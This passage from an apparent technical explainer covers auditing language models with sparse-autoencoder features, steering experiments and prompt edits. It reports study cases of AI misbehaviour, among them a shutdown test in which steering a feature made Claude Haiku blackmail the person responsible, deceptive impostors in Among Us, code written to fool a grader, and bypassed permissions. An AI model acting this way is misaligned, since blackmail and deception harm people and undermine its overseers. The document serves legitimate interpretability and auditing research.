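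| Experiments on the cause of one behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $1.90 per behaviour |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's cost estimate for GPT-5.4 may be too low, because the same method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the cost they measured. InterpAgent used about 17,000 tokens and three minutes per feature, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's long runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens.

At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, checking the 25 results of one search would cost $10 to $43. Checking a million features would cost at least $390,000, while one-shot labels for them would cost about $200 at the price Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured with GPT-4o mini. It therefore makes sense to check labels during an audit, when the agent knows which features matter, rather than check the whole database in advance. The agent can get a new description of every search result and run the full procedure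 only on features it plans to cite in its report.

The last row of the table shows another way to spend the same money. In *Would this change your answer?*, an agent ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how often the target still did the same thing. Such experiments show what the target does more directly than checking a label. Checking the label matters more when the report makes a claim about what the target represents internally.

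### Whether checking improves an audit

A more accurate label helps an auditor only if it leads to a better conclusion. No published study appears to have compared audits where agents check feature labels with audits where they don't.

The closest experiment, in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether labels help an agent predict a model's behaviour. The agent read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Some agents could also make up to five calls, choosing up to 32 tokens in each, to see the 15 most active features at each token with their Neuronpedia labels.

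The researchers scored the agents by the chance that they gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B-IT, the labels did not help any of the three models that served as the agent:

| Agent | Transcript only | With SAE features and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

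Claude Opus 4.8 took the labels into account, changing its answer on 13% of the claims where the edit had an effect and on 8% of the others. About three quarters of these changes were towards saying the edit would make no difference.

These agents could not check the labels. The tool showed them no example texts, and they were not allowed to run new texts through the target because that would have been close to running the experiment they had to predict. Wrong labels may therefore have cancelled out the benefit of correct ones, in which case checking could have helped.

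Even accurate labels might not have been enough, because a label only describes what a feature responds to, and the agents had to judge whether one thing caused another. The researchers examined this with natural language autoencoders, whose output is easier to read. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

Checking labels could make an audit worse by using up the agent's time. Agents in AuditBench questioned the target less when they had Petri's summaries to read. An agent that spends most of its budget perfecting labels may likewise ask too few questions to find the behaviour.

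The swapped-label experiment described earlier could measure both effects. Researchers would give all agents the same token limit, give half of them example texts and a tool for running new ones, and compare how many in each group followed the wrong label and how many found the planted behaviour. To detect an increase in the success rate from 35% to 45%, they would need about 370 independent runs per group. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, so an experiment of this size is feasible, although 16 runs on the same target provide less information than 16 runs on different targets.

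## Testing whether a feature affects the behaviour, and what to report

A feature can have an accurate label and be active exactly when the target misbehaves, yet have no effect on the misbehaviour. Its activation shows that some information is present at a token, but not that later layers use it to predict the next token. To find out whether they do, the agent has to change the feature or the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

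### Two features for "green"

In an example from its May 2026 interpretability update, Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features for "green" were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. The texts that activated them most strongly were alike, and both features promoted output tokens for "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

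These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, and the researchers traced which later features each one feeds. The feature with no effect mostly feeds features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. The other feeds features for colour names in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green". The first feature should therefore matter when the answer is a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature that has no effect on one prompt may determine the answer on another, so an agent should report "no effect" only for the prompts it tested.

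The researchers then put together ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature at the top, 1 means always at the bottom, and random guessing would average 0.5:

| What Opus saw about each feature | Score |
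|---|---|
| Strongest example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Most labelling models work from example texts, but Opus scored close to chance with these. The later features helped more than the promoted tokens, though even the best score is far from 0. Example texts would probably do better on an ordinary list, because Anthropic chose features that looked alike. The test was small, and Anthropic calls the results preliminary in its update.

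The same method distinguished between several desperation features in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku usually recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. One of the features fed features about acting on desperation, while the rest fed features about discussing it. Raising the first made Haiku blackmail the person, and raising the others had no effect.

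This shows that raising the feature can produce blackmail. To show that the feature is responsible when an unsteered model blackmails someone, researchers would have to inhibit it in such a case and see the blackmail stop.

### Why inhibiting a feature may change nothing

The hex feature had no effect on the question about grass because the answer didn't depend on the features it feeds. A feature can also become active too late to affect the behaviour. If a deception feature responds to a false sentence that the model has just written, inhibiting the feature can't prevent that sentence.

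Inhibition can also miss a feature that contributes, because other features may make up for it. Suppose "Green" leads "Red" by 4 points in the model's output scores, and two features each add 3 points to "Green". Inhibiting either feature leaves a lead of 1, so "Green" is still the most likely answer. Inhibiting both puts "Red" ahead by 2. An agent that tested the features one at a time and looked only at the answers would wrongly dismiss both.

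Measuring probabilities would reveal the contribution. If these are the only two possible answers, a lead of 4 gives "Green" a probability of 98%, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. An agent with access to the output probabilities should therefore compare them as well as the text.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting the feature | The behaviour depends on the feature on these prompts | Other features make up for it, or the change damages the text |
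| Raising the feature | The feature can produce the behaviour | The activation is far higher than any the model reaches by itself |
| Steering up and down at several strengths | Whether the effect grows steadily, reverses or ends in broken text | The agent picks the one strength that fits the label |
| Editing the prompt and resampling | The behaviour depends on something in the prompt | The edit changes several things, or the cause is not in the prompt |

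In the shop audit, suppose the agent suspects the feature labelled "reassuring phrases in product support". It asks the chatbot about the faulty kettle 50 times under each of five conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Answers that hide a fault | Answers that make sense |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 50 |
| Feature inhibited | 14 | 48 |
| Random direction, equally large change | 38 | 49 |
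| Feature raised | 47 | 46 |
| "Keep customers confident" removed from the instructions | 6 | 50 |

Inhibiting the feature reduces the hidden faults, and the comparison with a random direction shows that this isn't just from disturbing the model. The agent can report that the feature contributes to the behaviour on this question. But removing one line from the instructions has a larger effect, and testing this requires no interpretability tools.

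### The steering effect in Anthropic's auditing game

In its auditing game, Anthropic used steering to look for features that had contributed to text the target had already written, such as the chocolate in the omelette recipe. For a prompt $P$, a continuation $C$ and a feature $f$, the steering effect at strength $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}_\alpha(f; C \mid P) = \log p\big(C \mid P;\ f \leftarrow (1+\alpha)f(P)\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P;\ f \leftarrow (1-\alpha)f(P)\big)$$

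Here $f(P)$ is the feature's ordinary activation, and the arrow means the researchers replace it with the new value at every token. They leave the other features unchanged and add back the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

Suppose the feature's activation is 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula compares an activation of 4 with one of 0, which means doubling the feature versus removing it. With $\alpha = 4$, it compares 10 with −6, which the SAE can never produce. If the continuation has a probability of 8% with the feature raised and 2% with it lowered, the steering effect is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. A feature that isn't active on the text always has an effect of zero, because multiplying its activation of zero leaves it at zero.

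The researchers met two difficulties. For some behaviours, the signs ran the wrong way, so that raising a feature about reward-model bias made the biased text much less likely. They could not explain this, and also ranked features by the size of the effect alone. The ranking also depended on the strength of the intervention, and a large one worked better. The table gives the rank of the best-placed reward-model feature among the SAE's million features, with ">100" where none reached the top 100:

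| Behaviour | Signed, $\alpha=1$ | Signed, $\alpha=4$ | Size only, $\alpha=1$ | Size only, $\alpha=4$ | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic numbers after the names of elements | 63 | >100 | >100 | 63 | 18 |
| Chocolate in a recipe | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| Exclamation marks in Portuguese | >100 | >100 | >100 | 16 | 40 |
| A verse about the poem itself | 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 51 |
| Colour words in Spanish | >100 | 17 | >100 | 30 | 62 |
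| Compliments in Chinese | >100 | >100 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

Of the four steering rankings, only the one by size of effect at $\alpha = 4$ found a relevant feature for all six behaviours. Ranking by summed activation also found one for all six, though lower in the list for five of them. But the researchers chose the steering settings after seeing the results, and warn that they may not work elsewhere. An agent that used the signed effect at $\alpha = 1$, the more natural choice, would have missed the relevant features for half of the behaviours.

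An agent can reasonably ignore the sign of a feature's effect when it only wants a list of features to read. Ignoring the sign is harder to defend when the report claims that a feature promotes the behaviour, because a large negative effect is evidence that the feature suppresses it.

### When a label doesn't predict the effect of steering

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined labels that describe when a feature is active but not what it does. They argue that researchers usually test a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which can hide what happens at other strengths. They use a grid that covers a range of strengths and, at each strength, compares steering one feature, several features together, and random directions that disturb the model equally.

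They steer by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations $h$ at every token:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $c$ sets the strength. Unlike Anthropic's method, this also changes the activations at tokens where the feature is inactive. In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, the activations have an average length of about 1,577, and $c$ ranged from −1,000 to 1,000.

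One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on texts such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity and collected 12 answers to each at every strength:

| $c$ | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

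If the label were right, raising the feature should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. Instead, at +500 the model often replaced them with musings about contemplation and introspection. An agent that only lowered the feature would have seen the disclaimers disappear and might have thought this confirmed the label.

Some of the change came from damage to the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A common check for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row flagged none of them. An agent that relies on this check can mistake broken text for a change in behaviour.

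Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B. Lowering a feature with a similar label reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, in a set of 36. At the same strength, every answer was written as "we", up from 5.6%, and 88.9% passed the stricter check for repetition.

Two other Qwen features show why the agent needs to test several strengths. For a feature labelled "humans creating art", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, then dipped slightly. For one labelled "metaphysical questions", the share also rose and then fell, but by +1,000 most answers were word loops or nonsense. The agent can distinguish that kind of fall from a real change of style only by checking how much of the text is readable.

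Steering several features together had effects that steering them singly did not. The researchers steered three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. Lowering any one of them by 500 left unrelated answers, such as a soup recipe, intact. Lowering all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with invented codes in place of the content. By a strict count, 7 of 72 answers contained such codes. Random directions that disturbed the model about as much produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, though they often damaged the text in other ways.

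In Llama 3.1 8B, however, lowering one feature did about as much damage as lowering three when the total change was the same size. An agent that steers several features together therefore has to compare the result with that of an equally large change to one feature before concluding that the combination matters.

The study doesn't show how often labels fail like this. The researchers applied a rule fixed in advance to 50 Qwen features and found no other convincing case, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style. They also wrote their labels from the models' own answers to a narrow set of prompts, so labels in a public database might be more or less reliable.

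### Steering against deception in Among Us

In the game Among Us, impostors must deceive their crewmates to win. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a version for language models and found two SAE features that detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) also found that suppressing deception features generally failed to stop the lies, though the Among Us features differed in that they worked as detectors. A report can cite such a feature as a sign of deception, but not as its cause.

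Steering with an honesty vector instead of SAE features gave a better result in the same game. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B that steered only the impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to about 95% with one steering method and 80% with another.

The experiment measured how often the impostors won, not how often they lied, so they might have lost for some reason other than lying less. The researchers attribute the change to honesty because neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. If they are right, steering might still reduce lying even though two features failed to. The model may represent honesty in a direction that no single SAE feature captures.

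### Testing causes by editing the prompt

An agent can also look for causes in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, a pipeline in which agents find unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations and explain them by editing prompts.

For example, Gemma-3-27B-IT had to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the top of the range as 9, apparently because it inferred the limit from the name `max`. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

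Other edits ruled out competing explanations. The error rate was still about 93% without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code did not cause the errors. The rate fell only to about 73% when an added comment explained what the parameters did.

Editing the prompt can also provide evidence against the model's own explanation. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was at the top of the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

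The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, where the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims). The false claims came from explanations that the investigating agent had considered worth testing, so they were not obviously wrong.

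### Predicting the effects of edits with interpretability tools

In the prediction test described earlier, where SAE labels didn't help, agents had to judge which of these claims were true. Some agents could call an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead of the SAE. The table gives all the scores on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Agent | Transcript only | SAE | Activation oracle | NLA |
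|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini. The claims in the table are about Gemma-3-27B-IT, and the researchers found no benefit on Qwen3-8B either. They varied the number of calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. With Opus, the score changes ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Removing all quality filters, which increased the number of claims from 1,294 to 4,433, didn't change the conclusion.

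The tools' output contained some information, but the NLA's descriptions mostly repeated what an agent could already read. A model that judged these descriptions found a clue supporting the claimed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The clues alone gave a score of only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims, and adding them to the agent's predictions raised the score by 0.001.

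The descriptions also made the agent more sceptical. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. Since the descriptions almost never included causal statements, the agent often treated the absence of one as evidence against a link.

In a trial run, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent that read them wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. It lowered its probability that the change would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. The agent that saw only the transcript had noticed where the name came from.

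The NLA did help in another case. Gemma explained a piece of computer-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the agent had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation for the code without its context. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation at every token of the explanation and didn't mention the context. This suggested a memorised association, and the agent correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72.

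The researchers think these behaviours differ from those in auditing games, where a planted behaviour often makes a model represent concepts that are absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in a game of Taboo. An agent can notice that those concepts are out of place. When `max` and `min` mislead a model, the cause is already in the prompt, so a feature for it looks unremarkable.

The experiment covers only tools that read activations and doesn't test steering. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Current tools may also miss a causal link that is present in the activations, or the link may be visible only in the model's weights.

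### Whether the result applies to system cards

Anthropic often uses such tools for its system cards, the reports it publishes on a new model's capabilities and safety. In a post on *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers explain why their result may not apply to this work. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Investigators also often concentrate on unusually specific or surprising output, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

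System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew its cleanup code was hiding misbehaviour. Detecting such a belief can be useful even if it doesn't help predict the effect of an edit. But investigators often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive.

Claims about a model's beliefs often imply something about causes, so the two kinds of claim differ less than they seem to. If a system card reports that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief. The researchers conclude that causal claims from these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests with known answers. Where possible, an auditor should check such claims by editing the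 prompt or changing the activations.

They also point out that most case studies in system cards include no comparison with simply reading the transcript. In a small test of how much reading alone can suggest, they took four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, both models had the published cause among their top three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the English prompt that got a Russian reply, Opus 4.5 ranked the faulty training data first in three attempts and in the top three in six.

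An agent may guess a cause without knowing whether the guess is right, so a tool may still help it choose between guesses. But an auditor can't credit the tool with a discovery without knowing what the agent would have thought of anyway. A simple precaution is to have a copy of the agent read the transcripts and write down its hypotheses before anyone opens the feature database.

### What an audit report should record

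A reader can judge a claim based on features only if the report shows how the agent found and tested them. The shop audit's report might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and database version | Chatbot version 3; SAE for layer 20 with 100,000 features, trained on general web text; labels by one model, from the strongest passages |
| Queries and texts | "deception", "lying to customers" and "hiding product faults"; activation retrieval on 20 of the chatbot's replies about faulty products |
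| Cut-off | Top 25 labels per query; top 50 features per reply, by summed activation |
| Features opened | 14, with example texts from the whole range of activations |
| Features known only by label | 46 of the 60 different features that the queries returned |
| Checks passed and failed | "Deception" failed and became "accusations of lying, mostly by customers"; "reassuring phrases" passed on new texts |
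| Causal tests | Inhibiting "reassuring phrases" reduced hidden faults from 40 to 14 of 50 answers; a random direction left 38 |
| What the transcripts alone showed | The chatbot denied a fault listed in its instructions; a copy without the database had already suspected the line about customer confidence |

The database version matters because two SAEs for the same model can differ in the features an audit needs. During its auditing game, Anthropic used SAEs trained on a mixture of pretraining documents and a small share of chat data. It later found that SAEs trained on the pretraining documents alone had better features for reward-model bias, although those documents made up 96.6% of the mixture. If auditors report only that they searched "the model's SAE features", they leave out which SAEs they used, a choice that could have changed the result.

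The ranking rule and cut-off matter for the same reason. For the exclamation marks in Portuguese, three of Anthropic's four steering rankings had no reward-model feature in the top 100, and the fourth had one in 16th place. An agent that used one of those three could truthfully have reported finding nothing, even though a relevant feature was in the dictionary and active on the text.

If the report separates the features the agent opened from those it knew only by label, readers can see where the agent relied on the database's wording. The report can list an unopened feature as a lead but should not use it as evidence. It should also include failed checks. If the agent steered ten features at five strengths each, one striking result among the 50 is much weaker evidence than the same result from a single planned test.

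### What an empty search means

Suppose none of the queries had returned a feature for deception. The report could then make three quite different statements:

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "No deception feature was returned" | A record of the queries, the database version and the cut-off |
| "The model has no such feature" | Searches by label and by activation, an estimate of what they missed, and tests of the model's raw activations |
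| "The model does not deceive" | Tests of what the model does in situations where it could deceive someone |

An empty search supports only the statement that no deception feature was returned, because the search may have missed one.

Even a complete search would cover only the SAE's dictionary. The model may represent deception through several features together, or in the part of its activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. In either case, a classifier trained on the raw activations might still separate lies from true statements.

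Searching features can't establish that the model doesn't deceive, because that is a claim about behaviour. A model can lie while its "deception" features stay inactive, so the agent has to put the model in situations where it would benefit from lying and compare its answers with the facts. If the agent finds no lies in 300 independent conversations, the rate of lying in conversations of that kind could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The result may not hold for other kinds of conversation.

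For the shop audit, the agent could accurately write, "Three label queries returned no deception feature in their top 25 results, and we did not estimate how many relevant features they missed." The findings about the chatbot's honesty belong in a separate paragraph, with the number of conversations the agent tested and the number in which the chatbot hid a fault.
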